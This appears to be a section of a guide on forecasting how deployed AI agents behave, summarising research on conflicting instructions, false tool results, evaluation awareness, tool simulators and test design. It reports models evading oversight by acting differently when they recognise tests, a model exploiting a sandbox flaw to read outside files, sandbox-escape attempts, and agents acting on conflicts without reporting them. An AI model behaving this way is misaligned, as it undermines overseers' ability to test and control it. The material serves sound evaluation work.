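The operator's authority gave little protection in the Qwen models. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank the operator above the user, followed the operator's instruction more often than not, but for the smaller model this is true only among replies that followed some instruction. It followed the operator in 63% of those replies, and in 35% when replies in which it took no action are also counted.

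Oddly, in tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, models followed an operator's opening policy less often when it was in the real system message than when the researchers sent the same labelled text as a user message. The difference appeared in all 26 configurations and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. It may have little to do with authority, because these models' chat formats also put tool descriptions into the system message, beside the policy. The difference did not appear in formatting tasks, which need no such tools.

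Laddha and colleagues did not test any leading closed models, and most of their instructions were only one line long. When they placed the lines inside realistic text, with an operator prompt of about 200 words, the operator's win rate fell by 15 and 30 points in the two gpt-oss models. *IH-Benchmark* included closed models but did not compare the same instructions in both orders. The shop therefore has good reason to test the order of its policies, but there is no published figure it can use for a commercial model.

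Some sources have no agreed order of priority. Many agents load notes about a user's past preferences alongside "skill" files, in which a developer describes how to carry out a procedure. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested conflicts between the two in 52 scenarios, with 1,383 runs across three open-weight models. The models did not consistently follow either source. When a skill file required an action that the notes prohibited, such as deleting an account, Llama-3.3-70B followed the skill file in 97% of runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 28%.

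Pandey then added a sentence giving skill files absolute precedence, and GPT-OSS-20B took the prohibited action in 90% of runs. The sentence contained nothing about safety or permissions, and a developer might well add it to settle routine disagreements about server addresses. A forecaster who checked only whether it settled those disagreements would miss its effect on prohibited actions. Even with this sentence, the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, went against the rule in about 60% of conflicts over facts and procedures.

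When instructions conflict, a model's internal activity may show which one it will follow. According to *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user over the operator, but a simple calculation on its internal state could still predict which one it would follow in a given case. Adjusting that state raised the model's compliance with the operator from 13% to 53%. This evidence comes from one small model and four conflicts about matters such as formatting and style.

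### Do pairs predict larger conflicts?

Five sources of instructions form 10 pairs but 26 groups of two or more, and each group can appear in several orders. Testing only the pairs would save a lot of work if the results predicted how agents behave with larger groups.

A rule from the psychologist Duncan Luce makes this possible. It gives each option a strength, and the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of the options present:

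P(i) = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Suppose instructions A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. In pairs, A beats B with probability 4/6, or 67%, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability 4/5, or 80%. A forecaster could infer the ratio 4:2:1 from these pair results alone. When all three instructions are present, the rule gives probabilities of 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C, or 57%, 29% and 14%.

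The calculation works only if the odds between two options stay the same when a third appears, and they may not. For example, three shop policies might allow refunds for 14 days (A), 30 days (B) and 60 days (C). If a model leans strict in half of all conversations, ranking them ABC, and lenient in the other half, ranking them CBA, each policy wins exactly half of its two-way conflicts. The same is true of a model that uses all six possible rankings equally often.

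| | Any two-way conflict | A wins all three | B wins all three | C wins all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half ABC, half CBA | 50–50 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| All six rankings equally often | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When all three policies conflict, the first model never follows the 30-day policy, and the second follows it a third of the time. Luce's rule predicts a third for both. Testing more pairs would not reveal this difference, because the two models give identical pair results. A forecaster can learn which of a model's preferences occur together only by testing all three policies at once.

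Laddha and colleagues therefore measured how well conflicts between pairs of instructions predict larger ones in practice. They fitted several formulas to the pair results and used them to forecast conflicts among three to five instructions. In the table, 0% means a forecast was no better than giving every instruction the same chance of being followed, and 100% means it matched a forecast made from the outcomes observed for each group of sources in each order.

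| Forecast based on | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the conflicting instructions | 50–62% | 5–50% | 1% and 27% |
| Order, and whether each instruction comes before or after the task | 60–76% | 19–62% | 6% and 32% |

Knowing the task's position improved the forecast in every configuration. A line after the task may read as a correction to it. Giving each source its own strength, as Luce's rule does, improved the order-based forecast for both gpt-oss models and 10 of the 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but only 3 of the 10 Qwen 3 configurations. According to the published scores, it raised the two gpt-oss figures from 1% and 27% to about 12% and 43%.

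Results from pairs of sources therefore predict reasonably well for models that mostly respond to order, but poorly for the gpt-oss models. Even the forecast made from observed outcomes was right about which source won in only 44 to 70% of replies, because the same sources in the same order produced different winners in different scenarios or runs.

### When a tool returns something false

Conflicts of fact often begin when a tool returns something believable but false. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program for calculations. They then altered what these tools returned. For example, a search for the current German chancellor might return the name of a former one, Olaf Scholz.

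| Tool | False result appeared in the final answer | Same, where the model had been right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by a second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The second column is more informative, because a model that can't answer a question on its own has little choice but to rely on the tool. Even there, some deference is sensible. A model's training data stops at a certain date, so it should often accept a search result about who holds an office today. This reason doesn't apply to facts that never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results. When a search gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the German chancellor, the models still repeated it 12.6% of the time.

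Four larger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, repeated believable false search results about half the time. They repeated the false results 33 to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

Yang and colleagues also gave six models the same false information in the user's message. For web search, the source made little difference: the models adopted 77% of false results from the user and 75% from the tool. For calculations, they adopted 40.2% from the tool but only 1.8% from the user. A developer who tested the models by pasting false calculations into a chat would have underestimated the rate with a real tool by a factor of about 22. The two set-ups also differed in whether the model could call a tool, so the source of the false results may not fully explain the gap.

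Telling the models to check a suspicious result with further tool calls lowered adoption from 40% to 30% for calculations and from 75% to 70% for searches, and accuracy barely fell when the tools were right. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge lowered adoption for searches further, to 68%, but accuracy with correct results fell from 94% to 91%. More scepticism can therefore reduce overall accuracy when most results are correct, as they presumably are in the shop.

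### When the user insists

A false statement can also come from the user. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 tasks in which a simulated user contradicted common knowledge, a customer record or the more recent of two records. In one task, the user asked for the import tariff on sushi and said sushi came from Korea. Most agents calculated the tariff for Korea.

Which model did best depended on the kind of conflict. Gemini 3 Flash handled 80% of conflicts between old and new records but only 7% of conflicts with common knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was best at noticing that a customer's name did not match the email address on the account, but it missed about a quarter of these cases. An average over the three kinds would have hidden most of these differences. Each model attempted each task only once.

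Some agents noticed a conflict and then gave in. In one case, a database listed a valid phone number and another marked "Not in Use". Some models concluded that the second number had expired, but models such as GPT-5.1 used it after the user kept insisting. Lyu and colleagues give no overall rate for such reversals, but their examples show that a test can be too short if it ends with the agent's first correct answer. The shop should have its simulated customers object at least once.

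### Doubting a liar and believing a dissenter

Agents also receive conflicting information from one another. Anthropic tested whether Claude models could detect a liar by having a listening agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that a report might be false. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Newer models did better. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even at higher rates of lying, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

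In a second experiment, the opposite tendency helped. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were scattered among individual members. A group could succeed only if an agent spoke up against the apparent consensus and the others believed it. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached the right decision in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of every other model.

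Anthropic points out that adjusting a model's general level of trust to fix one of these failures would make the other worse. If three agents agree and a fourth contradicts them, the three should ignore the fourth if it is the lying scout but listen to it if it holds the decisive fact. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so one model can have both skills. But the other models' results show that progress in spotting lies is poor evidence that a group will listen to a lone dissenter.

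The shop faces both problems whenever a customer disputes a delivery date. Three of its systems may agree on 3 January only because they all copy the same courier file, and the customer may have a receipt dated 14 January. Another customer may have made up the later date. If the shop tests only with dishonest customers, an agent that disbelieves every customer will look best.

### Agents rarely mention a conflict

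Agents seldom report conflicts, though doing so would let the shop count them and fix its documents. In WhoWins, a search for particular phrases found that at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. In Pandey's experiment, the model disclosed nothing about the contradiction in 89% of runs. Of the 887 runs in which it acted by calling a tool, 98.8% contained no text. This is partly because models often call a tool without writing anything alongside it, but the action still goes ahead without a warning.

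A model may notice a conflict without mentioning it in its answer. Yang and colleagues found warnings in only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false search result or calculation. But when two Qwen models that write out their reasoning passed on a false calculation, they mentioned a conflict in that reasoning in 88 to 96% of runs and wrote down the correct number in 64 to 73%. A grader who saw only the answers would have missed most of these cases. Models from other companies mentioned conflicts less often, but the researchers could see only summaries of those models' reasoning.

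### Knowing when to stop

An agent that cannot resolve a conflict should ask a question or decline to act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair and refuse or ask a question in the other, which differs by a single detail that makes acting wrong. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0.

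The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly 80.6% of the time and held back correctly 59.1% of the time. Conflicts were the hardest of the eight kinds of problem. The models got an average of 28% of pairs right when pieces of evidence contradicted each other and 33% when the user's own requirements did. When the requirements conflicted, the models completed 90% of the tasks they should have completed but stopped on only 41% of those where they should have stopped.

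Within each model, success at the ordinary version of a task did not predict whether the model would stop when given the flawed version. The correlation was close to zero and usually slightly negative. The models also weren't noticeably more careful when the task would change something, such as a booking or a bank balance.

Seven models stopped too late, cancelling a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. This left the traveller without a seat, but a grader who read only the final message might count the response as a sensible request for clarification.

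Some conflicts cannot be resolved from the available records. For example, a person may prefer phone calls in one setting and emails in another, and a request may not show which preference applies. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested such cases in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* and found that models were better at recognising the conflict than at adjusting their advice or asking for the missing detail. An agent that correctly describes a contradiction in a test may therefore still act as if there were none.

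### Tools, colleagues and false reports together

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 600 tasks from Google and several universities, combines many of these difficulties. In a typical task, another agent reports that a software update has succeeded because it has read an old copy of the status page, but the current dashboard shows that the update is failing. The tested agent has to check the dashboard, reverse the update, and then release any files it has locked or hand the work on.

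GPT-6 Astra did best of the 15 models. It passed 66.8% of the checks but completed only 28.7% of the tasks, since a task counts only if the agent passes every required check. Lai and colleagues calculate that it would have completed only 13.8% if its failures had been independent. The actual figure is higher because the failures cluster in certain tasks. For a user who needs the whole job done, the share of checks passed greatly overstates how often the agent succeeds.

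Weaker models tended to accept the false report, while stronger ones more often checked the evidence. All of them had trouble with the final actions. Even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 failed more than 58% of these, often because they didn't release a lock or hand over a task. GPT-6 Astra usually stopped because it treated the job as finished, and rarely because it ran out of steps.

Fixing a conflict was harder for agents than investigating it. Across all the models, agents completed 28.1% of tasks that only required them to find out what was true, and 11.0% of tasks that also required them to fix the problem. The comparison uses 20 underlying scenarios, and the difference is borderline significant (p = 0.052). The average share of checks passed fell by only 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Part of the drop in completed tasks may therefore come from the fixing tasks having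 more steps, since a mistake at any step fails the whole task.

These results do not show how often agents notice a conflict by themselves, because the instructions told them that the reports contradicted each other. The benchmark also had no version without conflicts, so it is unknown how many of GPT-6 Astra's failures the conflicts caused.

### Two refund policies

The shop tests the agent on 500 test customers who bought something in December and ask for a refund on day 40. It runs each case twice, changing only which policy comes first in the system message. Suppose the agent refunds 400 customers when the holiday policy comes first and 100 when the returns policy does. The average refund rate, 50%, would not match the rate for either order. If the scaffold lists the most recently edited document first, correcting a typo in the returns policy could move it to the top and cut the refund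 rate from 80% to 20%, even though the model, the customers and the rules stay the same.

If a third department adds a policy for loyalty-card holders, the shop can't work out the new rate from tests of two policies at a time. It would have to test all three together, in each of the six possible orders. Deciding which policy applies and deleting the others is less work, so the shop keeps only the holiday policy.

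The order database and the courier's website give different delivery dates. The customer is asking for a refund on day 66 according to the database, which is too late, but on day 55 according to the website, which is in time. The shop tells the agent to pass such cases to an employee, and tests this with 500 pairs of cases that differ only in whether the two dates agree. Suppose the agent correctly settles 90% of the cases where the dates agree and passes 40% of the conflicting cases to an employee. It then handles both cases correctly in 30% to 40% of the pairs, depending on how much the two kinds of failure overlap. The shop could instead have the refund tool look up both dates and refuse to pay when only one of them puts the request within the deadline, which would block the refund even when the agent fails to notice the conflict.

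## Making a test resemble deployment

An artificial test can mislead a forecaster if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently, or if the test environment responds in ways the real one would not. The shop's tests could have both problems. Its invented customers write in full sentences and always give their order number, which few real customers do. Its dummy refund tool records payments without updating the order database, so an agent that checks the order afterwards will find no refund and may pay again. The shop would then count a double payment that might never have happened with its real systems.

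### Three measures of evaluation awareness

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

- Detection when asked: a fresh copy of the model reads the record of a run and classifies it as real use or a test.
- Stated awareness: a monitor, which is another copy of the model, reads the reasoning written during the run and flags any explicit statement that someone is testing the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.
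- Metagaming: a monitor flags any reasoning about the grader or other oversight, such as what an evaluator would like to see.

The table shows the share of runs each measure flagged. Scheming tests check whether a model secretly works against its instructions, and reward-hacking tests check whether it cheats to get a high score.

| Source of the runs | Classified as a test when asked | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
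|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

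GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 to 100% of the traditional test runs as tests, but only about 5% of real and simulated conversations. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were often from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The three measures can give very different results. On the maths questions, GPT-5.2 almost always recognised a test when asked, but its reasoning never stated that someone was testing its alignment. Averages can also hide large differences between tests. Nearly all the stated awareness in the 15 scheming tests came from one about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the monitor flagged 43.7% of roughly 6,000 runs. In eight of the other 14 tests, it flagged no runs.

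In the simulated conversations, GPT-5.2 replayed its own earlier conversations. Making a test look like deployment is harder in a real forecast, because the new model has to continue a conversation that an older model began.

### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models' "test" scores separated the two kinds with a discrimination of 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

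Whether a model classifies a run as a test can depend heavily on which question it is asked. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of runs from two work-related benchmarks as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the runs' motivation, but more than 89% when they asked about the runs' origin. The researchers therefore selected up to five questions from a list of 20, and did so separately for each model because questions chosen for one can work poorly for another.

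Asking a model whether it is being tested may also make it more suspicious. This does not affect how well its scores separate tests from real conversations if it raises every score equally, but it could if the question makes some real conversations look especially suspicious. Nobody has checked whether the models answer honestly. If they do, their ability to detect tests when asked is a rough upper limit on their ability to do so unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise it on its own.

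How real a conversation looks also depends on which model wrote it. All the judges in a six-model comparison rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations, and replacing up to nine of the last messages with the judge's own did not remove the effect. Deployment simulation replaces only the final answer, so traces of the original model remain in the earlier messages. If the shop switches to a model from another company, the old model's style in the November logs could make the replay look more or less like a test.

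### When recognition changes behaviour

Recognition distorts a forecast only if the model behaves differently as a result. Let a be the share of runs in which the model treats its situation as a test, and let f be its failure rate. If the test otherwise matches deployment,

test rate − deployment rate = (a in the test − a in deployment) × (f when it recognises a test − f when it does not)

Suppose the shop's agent treats 99% of test runs and 5% of real conversations as tests. It wrongly gives store credit to 2% of late customers when it thinks it is in a test and to 4% otherwise. The overall rate will be 2.02% in the test and 3.9% in deployment, so the test understates the deployment rate by a factor of 1.9. If the agent gave credit at the same rate in both cases, its ability to recognize tests would cause no error.

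Experiments that change only the description of the situation can estimate the second bracket. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on 200 harmful requests, either in their original form or with one of four added framings. Compliance changed by a statistically significant amount in only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Better behavior under observation would not explain why the models became just as cautious when told that the situation was real. Any serious framing may have made them more careful.

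When a model recognises a test, the direction of the effect on its behaviour can depend on what it thinks the test is for. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its safety. They then inserted one kind of reasoning or the other into runs that had contained neither, and ten of the 11 insertions shifted compliance in the expected direction. Two tests that a model recognises equally often could therefore bias a forecast in opposite directions.

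Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that when Anthropic suppressed signals of fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's stated awareness of being tested fell and its misbehaviour rose. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, suppression made that model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

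In other experiments, suppressing a model's awareness of being tested had little effect. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it left the self-preservation score of Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B almost unchanged, whereas inducing awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppression probably had little to remove, because only 0.8% of the model's normal answers contained words suggesting awareness. Awareness could have distorted the result of this test but apparently didn't.

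*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) used a simpler check. It compared how 15 models responded to preferences from the user and to preferences that arrived through a tool. The difference remained after leaving out the runs flagged for awareness, and in some models it grew slightly.

Filtering of this kind is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) distinguished test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six open models, with discrimination above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would show it.

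A model can also keep behaving differently in tests after statements that it is being tested are removed from its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints, notes about what kind of data a program expects, more often in tests than in deployment. They then regenerated parts of one model's reasoning until their detector found no statement of awareness. A 7% gap in the use of type hints remained. In a smaller model, the gap was 65%. Because the models were deliberately trained to behave this way, the result shows that filtering can fail, but not how often it fails with ordinary models.

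Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model did not always behave well when it seemed to recognise a test. Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text, mostly on runs of an early version that its monitoring had flagged. In some runs, the model seemed to recognise a test and behaved well, but never mentioned the test. In others, it seemed to recognise a test of whether it would refuse a request, and complied with the request. Because Anthropic did not choose the runs at random, they cannot be used to estimate how often either behaviour occurs.

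An unconvincing test can exaggerate danger as well as hide it, because a model that concludes nothing is real may take harmful actions it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic tests for this behavior directly and found it significantly less often in Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 than in Mythos 5. A model could also mistake deployment for a test, since GPT-5.2 classified about one in 19 real conversations as a test.

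Telling a model that it is deployed may not solve the problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model with a known marker behaviour that it showed more often in apparent tests. Telling the model that the situation was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also evaluate a deployed model.

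### Live systems or imitations

A realistic test of an agent with tools needs realistic tool results as well as a convincing conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result can depend on files, network services and the agent's own earlier actions. The tester could connect the agent to the real systems, but an unreleased agent could then leak data or cause damage during the test. Simulating the systems avoids most of that risk, but incorrect results from the simulation may lead the agent to act in ways it never would in deployment.

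Imitations are not perfectly safe either. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but has also found that models try to get out of the sandbox when a task is impossible from inside. An imitation with a missing file or broken tool can therefore provoke behaviour that a complete one would not.

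Williams and colleagues use a second language model to imitate the tools. The agent sends its tool call to this simulator, which writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. The simulator has four aids:

- It can read the original run, so it can return the same result for an identical call and a plausible variation for a similar one. It can also reproduce failures such as a service outage, which matter because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour.
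- It has a copy of the code from the time of the original run, including files that nobody had yet added to the project's official history. It can run commands on this copy and return the real output, provided that they don't need a network or other outside systems.
- It can search a store of past tool calls and responses from other conversations to see what a particular tool usually returns.
- It has read-only access to network services, so it can look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

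The record of the original run becomes less useful as the new model's actions diverge from the old model's. If the old model never opened a certain file, the file's contents will be missing from the record but still available in the copy of the code. For a service outside that copy, the simulator has to infer an answer from past responses or a read-only look-up.

The shop could do much the same with its November records. It would need a copy of the order database for each date, since today's database would show parcels that were missing in November as delivered. The courier's live website would also show current information, even with read-only access, so the shop's simulator should use the stored November response whenever there is one.

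### Telling simulated runs from real ones

To test the simulator, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees worked with the company's coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 read the beginning of a run, followed by the real final turn and a simulated one in random order, and had to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would pick the simulated turn half the time.

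The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons without the four aids and in 49.5% with all of them. Each aid that the researchers tested seemed to help on its own, and the benefits added up. The researchers had also spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, so the judge was not deliberately weak.

A score near 50% does not prove that simulated and real runs are the same. The judge would also score 50% if it always spotted simulated web searches and always mistook simulated file edits for real ones. GPT-5.4 powered both the simulator and the judge, so they may overlook the same errors, as the shop's three refund checkers did. The runs also came from different models, with GPT-5.4 producing the real ones and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones. The judge still could not reliably tell them apart, so it may also miss differences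 that matter to a forecast.

Misbehaviour rates are more directly relevant to forecasting. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding work with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates were only just within the margin of error of those in real use. This is good evidence that the simulated tools did not greatly distort that model's behaviour, but it is the easiest case to simulate, because a model replaying its own work will often make the same tool calls again. In the same simulation, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The match for GPT-5.4 makes it more believable that GPT-5.5 would also misbehave more in real use, but does not confirm it.

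The runs came from one company's employees, and only from work for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. A shop's customers write differently, and its tools return different results. Like the ChatGPT simulations, this simulation covered only the final turn, and it did not reproduce other agents or their reactions. The shop could simulate a customer's agent in the test, but the forecast would then depend on how persistent the shop made that agent.

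### A checklist for realism

A plausible task may do more than added detail to make a scenario convincing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested open models in scenarios designed to tempt agents into misconduct and found that the models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system message eliminated this awareness. For the shop, a believable reason for the refund request may therefore matter more than a believable street address.

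| Question about the test | How to check | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model recognise it? | Mix test runs with real ones and ask in several wordings | Complete order numbers may give the invented customers away |
| Does recognition change the behaviour being forecast? | Run the same cases with test cues added and removed | Compare store credit rates, not just answers about testing |
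| Would anyone set this task? | Look for similar requests in real records | Few customers ask an assistant to recite the refund policy |
| Do the tools answer as the real ones would, including when they fail? | Replay the current model on its own past work and compare rates | Include November's courier outages |
| Do the agent's actions have lasting effects? | Make a change, then look it up with another tool | A refund should appear in the order database |
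| Does the information come from the right date? | Compare a sample of look-ups with the original records | A parcel lost in November should still be missing |
| Do other people and agents react? | Let the run continue after the agent's first answer | A refused customer should be able to ask again |
| Can the test affect anything real? | Try to reach live systems from inside it before the agent does | The test must have no working payment details |

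Suppose the shop's agent made 12 double payments in 1,000 test refunds. The shop finds that its refund tool fails the fifth check, connects it to a copy of the order database and repeats the test. This time the agent makes two double payments. The original test setup probably caused most of the first 12, so a forecast based on them would have been about six times too high.

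## Choosing tests, sample sizes and checks after release

Once its test environment behaves like its real systems, the shop can plan the tests themselves. A workable order is:

1. Write down the forecast, including how someone will check it.
2. List how deployment will differ from development.
3. Test each difference alone and in combination.
4. Choose the number of runs from the lowest failure rate that matters.
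5. Release the agent in stages, and decide beforehand what would pause the release.
6. Compare the forecast with what the agent did.
7. State which changes make the forecast void. It is best to write this list before release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the forecast.

For the first step, the shop might write: "In its first 10,000 conversations, the agent will try to pay about 20 forbidden refunds, and fewer than 30, as counted by our refund grader and confirmed by an employee." The employee's check matters because false alarms can outnumber real cases when a behaviour is rare. If the grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent conversations and the real failure occurs in one in 10,000 conversations, about ten of every 11 flags will be false.

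### Testing differences alone and together

A tester can learn what effect a difference has by changing only that, as Yu and colleagues did with their transfer tool. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that store past conversations, compares each kind of memory with a version that retrieves nothing, which isolates the risk that memory adds.

Such tests don't show what happens when two differences occur together. Suppose the shop's software does not yet block late refunds. The table gives new, illustrative round figures for the share of conversations in which the agent wrongly grants a late refund.

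| | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Refund tool | 0.4% | 3% |

The tool alone multiplies the rate by 4 and the second agent alone doubles it. If the effects multiply, the rate with both should be 0.1% × 4 × 2, or 0.8%. If they add, it should be 0.1% + 0.3% + 0.1%, or 0.5%. The observed 3% is far above either figure, so there is an interaction effect. Perhaps the agent that talks to customers leaves the delivery date out of its notes, which does little harm unless the agent that reads them can make payments.

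With a smaller result, such as 0.8%, the shop would find an interaction effect if it added the two individual effects but not if it multiplied them. Adding makes more sense if the tool and the second agent create separate ways to fail, while multiplying makes more sense if each makes the same weakness worse. The shop should say in advance which method it will use.

It should also allow for chance. If each figure comes from 10,000 conversations, the prediction of 80 wrong refunds is based on counts of 10, 20 and 40. The uncertainty in all three gives the prediction a 95% range of roughly 35 to 180. The observed 300 is clearly outside that range, but 150 would have been within it.

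The shop plans to release the agents and the tool together, so it makes sense to test that combination first. If the rate is acceptable, the other three tests are optional. They become useful if the rate is too high and the shop needs to know what to fix.

### Too many combinations

Every condition that can be on or off doubles the number of combinations. Four such conditions give 16 combinations, and ten optional tools give 1,024. If a run costs 10 cents and each combination needs 10,000 runs, testing all 16 costs $16,000 and testing all 1,024 costs just over $1 million.

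When there are too many combinations of conditions to test them all, software testers often use a covering array, a list of tests that includes every combination of settings for each pair of conditions, or each group of three, and so on. For example, five tests can cover every pair among four conditions with two settings each.

| Test | Refund tool | Second agent | Contradictory policies | Long conversation |
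|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off | On |
| 5 | On | On | On | Off |

With ten tools, a tester needs only six tests to cover all four combinations of on and off for every pair of tools. The tester switches every tool off in one test, and switches each tool on in a different set of three of the other five. There are exactly ten such sets, one for each tool. The test with every tool off covers the case where both tools in a pair are off. Any two sets share at least one test, in which both tools are on, and each set includes a test that the other leaves out, in which only one of the two tools is on.

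The case for covering arrays comes from records of ordinary software faults. Studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two conditions caused most failures, according to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to a NIST bulletin (2016), no failure found by then had required more than six. But in a web server described in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, single values caused about 40% of failures and pairs caused another 30%, so testing every pair would have guaranteed finding only about 70% of them.

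None of the five tests in the table has all four conditions on, and none has the refund tool on with everything else off. If the shop intends to release either combination, it has to add a test for it.

Agents also fail the same test only some of the time. JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays*, part of a statistics program's manual, says the tests will detect a faulty combination if every test containing it fails. But if the tool and the second agent together cause a wrong refund in 3% of conversations, one run of test 4 will probably not produce one. The shop needs 99 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong refund.

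A covering array also cannot measure an interaction effect. The tool and the second agent are both on in tests 4 and 5, but a third condition is also on in each. To separate their joint effect from other effects, the shop needs to test all four cells of the earlier table with the other conditions held fixed. A covering array can find problems in few tests, and the shop can then measure them with a fuller set.

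We don't know whether agents follow the same pattern as ordinary software. In the experiments on conflicting instructions described earlier, results from pairs of instructions sometimes predicted results from larger groups poorly, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that they do.

### The case for testing the whole system

The earlier advice to test a team of agents as a whole comes from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026. The institute adds that tests that use single questions and answers will generally miss the failures that agents cause together.

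The institute recommends starting in a closed environment with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more as confidence grows. Testers should also cause faults on purpose and measure whether the system contains or amplifies them. They might make one agent unavailable, corrupt an intermediate result, delay a reply or make two tools return conflicting results.

The people who oversee the agents need testing too. The shop could slip 50 forbidden refunds into the requests its employees review on a normal day. If they catch 30, the shop should assume in its forecast that human review stops about 60% of forbidden refunds. Employees who know about the test may catch more than usual.

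The institute says the cost of testing can become prohibitive. The number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and testers have to repeat every run because results vary. The set of agents may also change after release. Existing methods therefore rely on simplified simulations, which leave a wide gap between what people test and what happens in use. The institute calls for new methods to close this gap but does not offer one.

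Testing the whole system is affordable when it has two agents and a few tools, and the refund example shows why it is worth the money. Whole-system testing is harder when customers send their own agents, because the shop doesn't control those agents and can test only against imitations of them.

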